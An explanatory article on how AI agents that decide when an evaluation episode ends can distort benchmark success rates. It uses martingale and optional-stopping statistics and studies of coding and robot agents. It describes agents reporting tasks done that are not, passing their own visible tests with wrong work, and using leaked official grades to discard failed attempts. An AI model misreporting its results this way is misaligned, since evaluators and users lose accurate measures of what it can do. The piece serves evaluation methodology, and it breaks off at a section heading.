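# How success rates are inflated when AI agents decide when an evaluation episode ends

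## How an agent evaluation runs and who ends it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching the web, editing files, running programs or steering a robot arm. Developers, buyers and government testers compare agents by their success rates, the share of tasks on which an agent achieved the required result. Many of these tests let the agent decide when a task is finished, as it must in actual use. This gives the agent some control over the measurement, so the published rate can differ from the rate the evaluators wanted to know.

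### From task to score

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for judging the results. Each task pairs an instruction with a starting state, such as a code repository with a known bug. The model acts on this environment only through a program called the scaffold (or harness). The scaffold shows the model the current state as text or images, turns its reply into an action, executes the action and returns the result, then repeats the cycle. The same model can score quite differently under different scaffolds. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 benchmarks, therefore treats each pair of model and scaffold as an agent, and counts 745 agents built from 343 models.

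An episode, also called a trial or rollout, is one run of an agent on one task, from the first observation to whatever ends it. An attempt is a try at the task from a fresh start, and an episode usually contains only one. An agent that fixes a mistake along the way is making a revision within that attempt, while starting over from the beginning is a retry.

When the episode is over, the benchmark's own grader inspects the result and issues the official grade, which the agent should not see before it stops. The agent can see visible checks, such as tests it wrote itself, an error message that has gone away, or a page reading "order confirmed". These checks can disagree with the official grade. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, where the outcome is whether a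 reservation exists in the database. Whoever ends the episode, the success rate also depends on the grading rule and is hard to interpret without it. On HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work with dozens of checks per task, Krsteski and colleagues found that 0.17% of episodes succeeded when every check had to pass and 30.28% when half of them sufficed.

The usual headline figure is pass@1, the chance of success in a single attempt, averaged over tasks. Its relative pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an agent with a 30% chance per attempt has a pass@2 of 51%. Evaluators do not know p, and they estimate pass@k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate in Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark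 of customer-service tasks, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all fail. When k = 1, the formula reduces to the average of c/n, the plain success rate. For work that must succeed every time, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, the chance that three attempts all succeed is about 42%.

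### The ways an episode ends

Most often, the agent ends the episode by submitting its answer. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the standard loop runs until the model calls a submit tool, according to the documentation page *ReAct Agent*. A model that stops using its tools without submitting receives a message encouraging it to continue or submit. By default, the model gets one submission. An evaluator can allow more, in which case the scorer runs after each one and the model may continue if the answer was wrong. Inspect's term for these is "attempts", although they are closer to revisions because the model continues from its existing work.

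In τ-bench, the episode ends when a second language model, which plays the customer, sends a stop message. The grader then compares the database with the correct final state. The agent still has some influence over when the episode ends, since what it tells the customer presumably affects how long the customer continues the conversation.

An episode can also end when the agent uses up its budget of actions, computing or time. Inspect can limit working time, which for most models excludes failed requests to the provider. Because working time can undercount, AISI's *setting limits* page advises capping total clock time as well. Some scaffolds let the agent give up. Software failures can end an episode too, and AISI warns that bugs during a run can make a pass rate understate what an agent can do.

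*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these endings vary between agents. It compares three agents on Mind2Act World, a simulated robot benchmark. The agents worked through the same 30 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with the same tools, including a command to give up. Each episode was limited to 150 decisions and a fixed amount of simulated time (the "physics budget"). Each agent ran 450 episodes in plain scenes ("Clean") and 450 in scenes with added clutter and altered lighting ("Random").

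| Agent and scenes | Agent chose to stop | Decisions ran out | Physics budget ran out | Environment flagged completion | Settled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Clean | 223 | 15 | 37 | 175 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Random | 237 | 14 | 38 | 161 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Clean | 175 | 160 | 50 | 64 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Random | 210 | 126 | 44 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini-4-Argon, Clean | 409 | 0 | 4 | 37 | 0 |
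| Gemini-4-Argon, Random | 420 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 0 |

Google's Gemini-4-Argon ended 92% of its episodes itself, after about 33 decisions on average, and almost never reached a limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 51% itself and averaged about 80 decisions. DeepSeek's model reached one of the two budget limits in 42% of its episodes. The scene setting made little difference to these results, so they seem to depend more on the agent than on its surroundings, at least under this one scaffold.

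The agent's decision to end an episode can also be an informative stop, meaning that anyone who knows the agent quit can guess the grade. Of the 460 episodes that GPT-6 Astra chose to end, only one succeeded, and in that one the task was already complete. The other 459 make up 78% of all its failures, and in 264 of them the agent had used no more than 100 of its 150 decisions. Huang and colleagues report that many of these stops came after the motion planner had rejected the poses the agent requested.

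None of this distorted the benchmark's success rates, because the grading did not depend on who ended the episode. The evaluator judged the physical state of the scene and gave agents no credit for declaring success. Running out of budget counted as failure, and the team reran episodes lost to infrastructure faults. The environment's completion flag did not guarantee a success either. GPT-6 Astra had 336 flags but only 311 successes. One of those successes came from an episode it had stopped itself, so at least 26 flagged episodes were not successes.

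### Success as deployed and ability at a set budget

The target quantity is the success rate the evaluators want to know, given a specified budget and number of allowed attempts. Inflation is the amount by which the reported rate exceeds the target quantity, and deflation is the amount by which it falls short.

Success as deployed is easily confused with ability at a set budget. The first is the chance that an agent leaves a passing result when it can stop at any point within the limits. The second is the chance that it succeeds if it keeps working until the budget runs out. Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks, gives up early on 30 and solves 50 of the other 70, but would have solved 10 of the abandoned tasks if it had continued. Its success as deployed is 50% and its ability at the set budget is 60%, so the reported 50% understates that ability by ten percentage points.

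In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. A verifier scores work in progress, and the best score counts. The agents themselves ended 66% of the runs, at a median of 32% of the budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, both since succeeded by newer models, stopped earliest. They ranked sixth and seventh in points gained per declared budget, but first and second in points gained per unit of working time. Part of this reversal is expected, because gains tend to be largest in the early hours, and models that stop early work only those hours. But when Zheng and colleagues compared all seven models over the same stretch, from 5% to 20% of the budget, the two still ranked first and third.

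The best evidence on whether stopping early lowered scores comes from other runs of the same model on the same task that were within five points of the stopped run when it ended and kept going. By the deadline, those runs had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE, a second benchmark of software tasks. Nobody made a stopped agent continue, so some unseen difference between the runs that stopped and those that continued may account for part of the gain. Still, the results suggest that the stopped runs had room to improve.

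A scaffold's design can determine which target quantity is measured. EdgeBench, another long-task benchmark that Zheng and colleagues discuss, does not let agents end an episode, so its scores come close to measuring ability at a set budget. Telling agents their budget also changes their behaviour. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents that kept querying a failing source answered at about the eighth action when told they had eight, and at about the sixteenth when told they had sixteen. With the larger budget, they made roughly twice as many tool calls but succeeded no more often. The definition of a target quantity is therefore incomplete unless it includes the budget and whether the agent knew it.

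### Stopping as part of the skill

One objection to treating the agent's control over stopping as a problem is that knowing when to stop is part of the job. An engineer who cannot tell whether a repair is finished is a worse engineer, and an evaluation that corrected for that weakness would make agents with poor judgement look better than they are.

The objection is right about many evaluations, and Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured the skill it refers to. They saved the state of the code after every step of a coding agent's run, then tested each distinct version against the official tests, which the agent never saw. Among runs that reached a correct fix at some point, the first edit to the source code was already correct in 38% to 82%, depending on the model and benchmark. The agents usually kept working, mostly on checking. In 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached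 a correct fix, later edits broke it and the agent submitted a wrong one.

The worst of these cases was the model Laguna-XS.2 on repair tasks in nine programming languages. It solved 48% of the tasks, and 8% of the runs that had held a correct fix ended without one. Crediting the agent with any correct version along the way would raise its score to about 52%. But a user receives the final version, so the extra four points would be inflation if the target is success as deployed. Giving up early can also lower the success rate. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that ended an episode as soon as the model predicted that the task was infeasible. The rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) used in failing episodes, and it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Some buyers would accept that trade, but an accurate success rate for such an agent includes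 the loss.

The arithmetic bears the objection out. Let $S_i$ be 1 if the agent's final result on task i passes the official grade and 0 if it does not, and let $p_i$ be the probability that it passes, given the agent, its stopping habits and the limits. With one attempt at each of N tasks,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i .$$

The right-hand side is success as deployed on those tasks. The agent may stop when it feels sure, when it is stuck, or for no reason at all, and the equation holds regardless, because every stopping habit is already inside $p_i$. A single evaluation still carries sampling error, about three points either way for GPT-6 Astra's 900 episodes if one treats them as independent. But the agent's choice of when to stop does not bias its pass@1. (Averages behave differently when the results so far decide how many observations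 enter them, which is the subject of the theory of stopped averages.)

This depends on allowing one attempt per task, hiding the official grade from the agent and counting every task in the denominator. An agent that could consult the official grader and keep working until it passed would still have a well-defined $p_i$, but its users would get a different one because they have no such grader to give it. Leaving episodes out of the denominator can greatly raise the success rate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 34.6% of its episodes on Mind2Act World. If the evaluators had excluded the episodes it chose to end, as if it had declined to take part, its rate would have been 70.5%, or 310 successes in 440 episodes. Gemini-4-Argon, with 42 successes in 900 episodes, could have risen from 4.7% to as much as 59%.

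Success rates can be inflated when an evaluation departs from these conditions. An agent may stop when it passes a visible check that also counts toward its score, or one that it can rerun until it passes by chance. The check then passes more often than the quality of the work warrants. The agent may get uncounted retries, so that a figure published as pass@1 is really pass@2 or pass@3. The evaluators may accept the agent's own report of completion instead of the official grade. Or the grader may never run on some episodes, which are then left out of the denominator or given credit by default because there was no check to fail.

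## What optional stopping does to an average

Optional stopping means using the results seen so far to decide when to stop collecting data. An agent's choice of when to stop does not bias pass@1 if every task contributes exactly one graded attempt. But when the number of attempts in an average depends on their results, the average can be too high or too low. The theory that predicts the direction of this bias is easiest to follow with coin tosses.

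### A fair game and a rule for leaving

Suppose a gambler wins $1 each time a fair coin lands heads and loses $1 each time it lands tails. The gambler's expected fortune after the next toss equals their current fortune. A martingale is any quantity whose expected next value, given everything observed so far, equals its present value.

A stopping time is a rule for when to end a process, based only on what has been observed so far. For a gambler betting on coin tosses, "leave after five tosses" and "leave at the first head" are both stopping times. "Leave when my winnings are at their highest" is not, because the gambler would have to know the later tosses to recognise the peak.

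The American mathematician Joseph Doob gave his name to the optional stopping theorem. If $M_0$ is the starting fortune and $M_T$ the fortune at a stopping time $T$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[M_T] = \mathbb{E}[M_0],$$

provided that at least one of these conditions holds:

- The number of tosses has a fixed upper limit.
- The expected number of tosses is finite, and the expected size of the next change in fortune, given the past, never exceeds some fixed amount.
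- The game is certain to end, and the fortune stays within fixed bounds until it does.

A gambler with unlimited time and credit who leaves once $1 ahead is certain to get there eventually, and so seems to beat a fair game. This rule fails all three conditions, since it has no time limit, its expected duration is infinite and the possible debt is unlimited. With a limit of three tosses, the average profit is zero. Of the eight equally likely sequences of three tosses, five let the gambler leave $1 ahead, and the other three end in losses of $1, $1 and $3, which cancel the gains exactly.

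### Why the total is fair and the rate is not

The same theorem applies to counting successes. Let each try succeed with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let $S_n$ be the number of successes in the first $n$ tries. The quantity $M_n = S_n - pn$ compares the successes with the number one would expect. A try raises it by $1-p$ with probability $p$ and lowers it by $p$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected change is $p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$, and $M_n$ is a martingale. No single change is larger than 1. If the expected number of tries $N$ is finite, the second of Doob's conditions holds, and $\mathbb{E}[S_N - pN] = 0$. Writing $S$ for the number of successes at the stop gives Wald's identity, named after the statistician Abraham Wald:

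$$\mathbb{E}[S] = p\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

No stopping time with a finite expected length can raise the expected number of successes, divided by the expected number of tries, above $p$. But a success rate is the ratio $S/N$ of successes to tries, and the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values.

In the three-toss game, half of all games open with heads and end at once, with a rate of 100% heads. The other half run to three tosses and average one-third heads. The average of the per-game rates is therefore 67%, even though the coin is fair. Counting only the tosses made, the eight equally likely sequences contain 8 heads in 16 tosses, or 50%. Averaging the per-game rates inflates the result because it gives a one-toss game, which is always heads, as much weight as a three-toss game.

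### Trying until the first success

Now let an agent try a task until it succeeds, with a 20% chance on each try. If the first success comes on try $N$, that episode's success rate is $1/N$, and the expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{p(1-p)^{n-1}}{n} = \frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}.$$

If each try succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$ and every episode ends at its first success, the per-episode success rates average about 0.40, twice the true chance. Running more episodes does not remove the bias, because the average converges to 0.40. Total successes divided by total tries does converge to 0.2, since each episode has one success and takes five tries on average.

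Real episodes have limits. *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (2008) studies sampling rules that stop at either a target or a maximum sample size, on the grounds that unlimited sampling is an idealisation. The following figures are for an agent that stops at its first success or at the limit, again with a 20% chance of success per try.

| Limit on tries | Average tries per episode | Total successes ÷ total tries | Average of per-episode rates | Episodes with a success |
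|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.80 | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| 3 | 2.44 | 20% | 32% | 49% |
| 5 | 3.36 | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 10 | 4.46 | 20% | 39% | 89% |
| None | 5.00 | 20% | 40% | 100% |

Most of the bias appears within the first few tries, and a limit of three already produces an average of 32%. The second-to-last column doesn't measure anything a user would want to know. The last column is pass@k, which is legitimate to report if the evaluators label it as such.

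Optional stopping can also bias the average downward. If testing ends at an agent's first failure, the per-episode success rates average about 11%, even though the agent has the same 20% chance of success on each attempt.

### Haldane's correction

In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane describes the difficulty of choosing how many blood cells to count before knowing roughly how common a cell type is. A count of 1,000 cells might give 20% with a standard error of 1.3 points, which is needlessly precise for many purposes. It might also give 1% with a standard error of 0.31 points, which is too imprecise to rule out 2%. Counting until a set number of the wanted cells has turned up avoids both outcomes, because a rarer type automatically gets a larger sample.

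The raw proportion $r/n$ is then too high on average, where $r$ is the chosen number of successes and $n$ the number of tries it took. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that a small change removes the bias:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{r-1}{n-1}.$$

For $r \geq 2$, the corrected rate $(r-1)/(n-1)$ equals the true success rate $p$ on average. The last try is always a success, because the count stops at the $r$-th success, and the other $r-1$ successes are equally likely to fall anywhere among the first $n-1$ tries. Given $n$, the chance that the first try succeeded is therefore $(r-1)/(n-1)$. Averaged over all possible values of $n$, this must equal the overall chance that a first try succeeds, which is $p$. An agent whose fifth success comes on its twentieth try has a raw rate of 5/20, or 25%, and a corrected rate of 4/19, or 21%.

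The case $r = 1$ matters most for agents, because they usually stop at their first success. The formula is undefined when $n = 1$, but an unbiased estimate still exists. The only one is pass@1, which is 1 if the first try succeeded and 0 if it did not. An unbiased estimate of $p$ from a single run to a first success must therefore ignore everything after the first try.

Pooling many runs reduces the bias. Ten episodes that each end at a first success are equivalent to one long count with $r = 10$. When $p = 0.2$, the raw ratio of total successes to total tries then averages about 0.217. With a hundred episodes it averages about 0.202, so correcting for the bias soon makes little difference. The scatter shrinks more slowly. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) states that Haldane's estimate has the smallest variance of any unbiased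 estimate, and that its mean squared error relative to $p^2$ stays below $1/(r-2)$ for $r \geq 3$. Guaranteeing a typical error of no more than 10% of $p$, for any $p$, therefore takes about 102 successes.

### Which way the bias points

Wald's identity also gives the size of the bias for any stopping time with a finite expected length. Since the successes $S$ equal the observed rate $\hat{p} = S/N$ times $N$, the identity becomes $\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}N] = p\,\mathbb{E}[N]$. Rearranging gives

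$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] - p = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{p}, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

When high rates go with short runs, the covariance between rate and run length is negative and the rate is too high on average. The rate is too low on average when high rates go with long runs.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, proved this formula in a more general setting. A multi-armed bandit is a model of an experimenter who draws repeatedly from several sources of unknown quality, called arms. An arm could be a model, a scaffold or a prompt. The experimenter can let the data influence three decisions, and the team worked out the effect of each when the other two do not depend on the data.

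Stopping is "optimistic" if a better result, with everything else unchanged, can only end the experiment sooner or leave its length the same. Optimistic stopping biases the sample mean upward. Examples include adding runs until a model's average passes a target and repeating a significance test until it succeeds. Norman Starr and Michael Woodroofe proved in 1968 that stopping when the average rises above any line fixed in advance biases it upward. Shin and colleagues' result covers more stopping rules because its condition is weaker.

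Optimistic choosing, where an arm with better results is more likely to be reported, also pushes the mean up. If ten scaffolds are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same spread, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true score.

Optimistic sampling, which gives more draws to arms that are doing well, has the opposite effect and makes an arm's sample mean too low on average. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) explain this bias in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. An arm that starts luckily gets more draws, which pull its average back towards the truth, while one that starts unluckily gets few further draws and keeps its poor average.

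Their smallest example has two coins and three tosses. The experimenter tosses each coin once and gives the third toss to whichever coin is ahead, or to the first coin if they are level. The bias in the second coin's observed share of heads is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the coins' chances of heads. If both coins are fair, the observed share of heads for each averages 43.75% instead of 50%. An evaluator who spends most of the budget on the models that looked best in the first few runs would therefore tend to underestimate every model's success rate, if the total number of runs is fixed and all models are reported.

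Shin and colleagues object that the title of Nie and colleagues' paper could mislead practitioners, because its result holds for an arm and a time that are both fixed in advance. In practice, people often stop when the data look convincing and then report the winner. The three effects bias the average in different directions, so the sign of the net bias depends on the procedure. For lil'UCB, a popular algorithm for finding the best arm, Shin and colleagues proved that the reported arm's average is biased upward. A team that searches for its best agent configuration this way and publishes the average from the search should expect a lower average on a fresh test.

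All of these results describe the average over every possible run, but the bias is different among runs that ended in a particular way. With a limit of five tries in the table above, the episodes that succeeded have an average rate of 54%, those that ran out of tries have a rate of 0%, and the overall average is 36%. The true chance of success is 20%, so the average is too high in the first group and too low in the second. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved this pattern for any test that stops either when the average crosses an upper threshold or when the budget runs out. In a test with both an upper and a lower threshold, the estimated difference between two arms is biased towards "the direction of decision", whichever arm is better.

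The same split occurs in clinical trials that may end after the first of two stages. In an example from *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, a guide for trial statisticians, trials that stop early tend to overstate the treatment's effect, while those that continue tend to understate it. A method's overall upward bias therefore does not imply that a low figure from a run that hit its limit is too high.

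### What counts as a toss when an agent is tested

In an agent evaluation, each officially graded attempt counts as one toss. The actions within an attempt are not tosses, because they aren't graded separately and each one changes the situation for the next. Choosing whether to stop after an attempt or make another can therefore distort the success rate, but stopping partway through an attempt doesn't change the number of tosses.

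Unlike a coin, an agent that keeps notes from a failed try may do better on the next one, so $p$ can change between tries. A modified form of Wald's identity still holds, in which the expected number of successes equals the expected sum of the chances of success on the tries actually made. Total successes over total tries then measures average performance across first and later tries, which may differ from performance on a first try.

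Pooling tries across tasks of different difficulty introduces a new error. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success per try on one task and 10% on another, and repeats each until it succeeds. Its average pass@1 is 30%. But the tasks take 2 and 10 tries on average, so the pooled rate tends to 2 successes in 12 tries, or about 17%, because the hard task accounts for most of the tries. Averaging the per-episode rates instead gives 47%, which is too high. Pooling each task's repeated episodes separately and then averaging over tasks recovers the 30%, as does using only first attempts.

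It also matters who controls the stopping rule, because evaluators can specify theirs in advance and calculate its effect. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes such a rule, developed at AISI. The software keeps testing items whose results are still uncertain and stops testing those with precise or stable estimates. In an evaluation of 200 items with ten planned runs each, it removed 57% to 97% of the trials across nine validation settings, with overall conclusions equivalent to those of the full run. The rule depends on precision rather than success, so it isn't designed to favor successes. When the success rate is near zero, a short run of failures may make an estimate look more precise than it is, so the software samples more cautiously there. Evaluators can also use e-processes, which are measures of evidence that stay valid whenever testing stops.

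When the agent decides when to stop, its stopping rule may be unknown. It may stop at its first success on one task and give up on the next, and Haldane's correction can't be applied without a known $r$. The agent may not even stop in line with its own assessment of its progress. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, unaided agents rarely stopped to answer after judging five results useless. When the scaffold enforced a stopping rule, success rose in seven of eight pre-registered tests, so moving the rule from the agent to the scaffold changed $p$ itself.

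A leaked official grade causes a separate problem, because it lets an agent discard failed attempts before they are recorded. In ordinary optional stopping, every toss stays in the record and the stop only determines how many there are. Suppose an agent produces up to five independent candidate solutions, each with a 20% chance of being correct, sees the official grade of each and submits the first that passes. It will succeed on 67% of tasks. If the log keeps only the submission, it shows one attempt per task and a 67% success rate, and the failed attempts can't be added back to the denominator. A larger benchmark would make the 67% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 20%.

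The agent is like someone who looks at each coin toss before deciding whether it counts. Someone who tosses a fair coin once and counts the toss only if it lands heads can record only heads. Wald's identity does not apply, because whether a toss is counted depends on its own result.

Research on self-correction, in which a language model reviews and revises its own answers, is a clear example. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) first followed earlier studies in using the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer, accuracy after self-correction fell below the starting level on every benchmark. The gains reported under the first method had therefore depended on using the correct answers.

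*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models that were told only whether their first answer was right. Compared with unaided reflection, this raised accuracy by between 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 points for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from the models keeping correct answers, which they did in 97% to 99.9% of cases. The leaked grade was more useful as a signal to stop than as a prompt to find a better answer, especially for the weaker models.

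The size of the gain also depends on the kind of question. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested small and mid-sized Llama models that received accurate feedback on whether an answer was wrong, but not on where the mistake was. With the better of two correction methods, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 9% to 25% on AIME, a mathematics contest with numerical answers. A majority vote over ten samples, with no access to the grades, reached 21%. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the same model went from 21% to 67%, while the majority vote reached only 31%. The correction method may explain some of this gain, but on a multiple-choice test each "wrong" also eliminates an option. With four options, guessing randomly among those remaining would score 75% within three guesses.

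## Stopping when a visible check passes

An agent that never sees the official grade needs another way to decide when its work is done. It usually relies on a visible check, such as the tests in a code repository, a validation score or another model's opinion. Because the check catches some bad work, waiting for it to pass can raise the true success rate a great deal. But the check also misses some errors, and each revision gives the agent another chance to pass with incorrect work.

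### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

The agent writes a first version of the work and runs the check. If the check passes, the agent submits that version and the episode ends. If it fails, the agent revises the work and reruns the check until a version passes or the budget runs out.

Suppose each version is correct with probability $p$, whatever came before it. The check passes every correct version and wrongly passes an incorrect one with probability $f$. The chance that any one version passes is then

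$$v = p + (1-p)f,$$

and a share $p/v$ of the passing versions are correct. If the agent stops at the first pass or after $n$ versions, its visible success rate $V_n$ and true success rate $T_n$ are

$$V_n = 1-(1-v)^n, \qquad T_n = \frac{p}{v}\,V_n,$$

and the gap between them is

$$V_n - T_n = \frac{(1-p)f}{v}\,V_n.$$

The table uses $p = 0.2$ and $f = 0.1$.

| Versions allowed | Visible success | True success | Gap in points |
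|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 20.0% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 48.2% | 34.4% | 13.8 |
| 3 | 62.7% | 44.8% | 17.9 |
| 5 | 80.7% | 57.6% | 23.0 |
| 10 | 96.3% | 68.8% | 27.5 |
| No limit | 100% | 71.4% | 28.6 |

With ten versions, true success more than triples, so the agent is right to use the check. The gap also more than triples, because more episodes end in a pass and about 29% of passes are false however many versions the agent may try.

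Passing the same check is weaker evidence of success when the task is harder. If only 5% of versions are correct, an agent that can try up to ten versions passes the visible check 79% of the time but solves the task only 27% of the time, so about two in three passes are false.

If the target quantity allows ten versions, the 69% in the table is not inflated, and an official grader that examines only the submitted version will report it correctly. The success rate is inflated when evaluators publish the 96% or let the visible check count toward the score.

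### When errors are correlated

Real revisions are not independent, and the effect on the gap depends on which errors repeat. Suppose first that the check passes all bad work on a tenth of tasks and catches every error on the rest. This could happen when an agent misreads the request and writes its tests from the same misreading. With ten versions, visible success is 90% and true success is 82%. The gap is 8 points however many versions the agent tries, because the first version always passes on that tenth of tasks.

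Now suppose that the agent solves a fifth of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, while the check still errs independently on each version. With ten versions, visible success is 72% and true success is 20%. The 52-point gap consists entirely of false passes.

A second check helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Two independent checks that each pass 10% of bad work would together pass 1%, and 96% of the versions that passed both would be correct. Rerunning the same test on unchanged code usually gives the same result.

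### What happens after coding agents see their tests pass

*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents gain by continuing to work after a visible check passes. It uses about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports from open-source Python projects, with two scaffolds, SWE-agent and the simpler mini-SWE-agent. The team recovered the agent's patch (its changes to the code) after every command, mostly by replaying the recorded commands, and scored each version with hidden tests.

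With this design, a stopping rule that only ends runs earlier can be tested without running the agent again, because the recorded run already contains the patch that the rule would have submitted. Comparing the rule with the full run on the same recording removes most of the random variation. In one task set, detecting a two-point change in the success rate took 56 tasks this way and 1,184 with separate runs. The method depends on accurate replay. The replayed final patch matched the recorded one in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, although this doesn't verify every intermediate patch.

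The visible check was a "self-test", meaning any run of the repository's own tests after the agent had changed the code. A self-test passed in 60% of the mini-SWE-agent runs with Qwen3.6-27B, the main model. The agent then ran another 18 commands on average, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of those runs, it submitted the same patch it had when the self-test passed. Most of the extra work by Cim and colleagues' agents was also checking.

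The team tested two main rules for when to submit a patch: "first pass", as soon as a self-test passes, and "twice passed", once the tests have passed twice on the same patch.

| Model and scaffold | Rule | Cost saved | Change in true success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | Twice passed (replication runs) | 22.8% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | First pass | 59.9% | −5.4 points |
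| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | Twice passed | 54.2% | −2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | First pass | 19.0% | +1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | Twice passed | 13.5% | +0.9 points |

For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the first-pass rule saved 24% to 31% of the cost and lost up to 3.9 points, depending on the set of tasks. For four other models (Qwen3-Coder, two versions of Gemma-4 and GLM-4.7-Flash), a self-test passed in at most 6% of runs, so the rules rarely applied.

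Yang and colleagues explain the differences by splitting the change in the success rate into three factors:

$$\Delta Q = -\,r \cdot u \cdot \delta.$$

Here $r$ is the share of runs in which the rule fires, and $u$ is the share of those runs in which the agent would later have changed its patch. The net repair $\delta$ is the share of those later changes that fix a wrong patch minus the share that break a correct one. For Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule fired in 88% of runs, the agent later changed its patch in 40% of those, and the net repair was 0.08. Multiplying the three gives the loss of 2.8 points.

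mini-SWE-agent's net repair was almost the same, at 0.07, but the agent changed its patch in only 10% of the stopped runs. Stopping it early therefore lowered its success rate by 0.3 points over all its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes broke more patches than they repaired, for a net repair of −0.18, so stopping it early raised its success rate.

Developers can measure the first two factors from ordinary logs, but they need hidden tests to measure the third. Without those tests, they can see how often stopping early would change the submission, but not whether the change would help.

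It is still unclear whether the twice-passed rule is safe. The team had decided in advance to call it "non-inferior" only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than two points. In the replication of 386 new runs, the estimated loss was one point, but the interval included losses of more than two, so the result neither shows serious harm nor rules it out. The rule had met this criterion under an earlier scoring method, which missed edits the agent had staged in the version-control system Git and so treated some real patches as empty. Correcting this moved the estimate from zero to −1.0, and the rule no longer met the criterion.

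Asking the agent to decide did not work. At the first passing self-test, Qwen3.6-27B agreed to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although its patch already passed the hidden tests in 61% to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue. Instructing it to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4% of the cost. Fine-tuning the model on its own runs, cut off once self-tests had passed twice, saved 30% over six training runs, with an average loss of 1.2 points and a range from a 3.1-point loss to a 1.2-point gain. All eight models were open and ran with reasoning modes off where possible, so frontier models may behave differently.

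Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where a self-test had passed. Even when the agent had run the test file that would later hold the hidden tests, 28% of the patches were wrong. These false passes usually persisted. In mini-SWE-agent, only 2% to 6% of the runs that passed a self-test did so on a wrong patch that the agent later fixed. Failures also clustered by task. When a first run failed, a second independent run succeeded only 16% of the time. The assumption that revisions are independent therefore fits these agents poorly, and more tries would add less true success than the formula predicts.

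### Lower success and inflated scores

Stopping too early lowers the true success rate, while counting visible passes as successes distorts the reported rate. The second effect can occur without the first. When Qwen3.6-27B ran in SWE-agent and chose when to stop, it saw a self-test pass in 90% of its runs, but its final patches passed the hidden tests in about 76%. Counting a passing self-test as a success would therefore overstate the success rate by about 14 points.

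Under the first-pass rule, true success falls to about 71%, while the share of runs with a visible pass stays at 90%. The overstatement grows to about 19 points, five of which come from early stopping. If the evaluator scores runs with the hidden tests instead, the published rate drops to 71%. That figure accurately measures the agent's success as deployed but understates what it could do with more work.

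Counting visible passes can also understate success. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model had a passing self-test in only 60% of its runs, but its final patches were correct in 66% to 75%, depending on the set of tasks. Many correct patches came from runs in which the team's software detected no passing self-test, partly because it didn't count scripts the agent wrote itself. Whether the count overstates or understates success therefore depends on how often an agent tests its work as well as how often the tests are wrong.

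### When the check cannot see success

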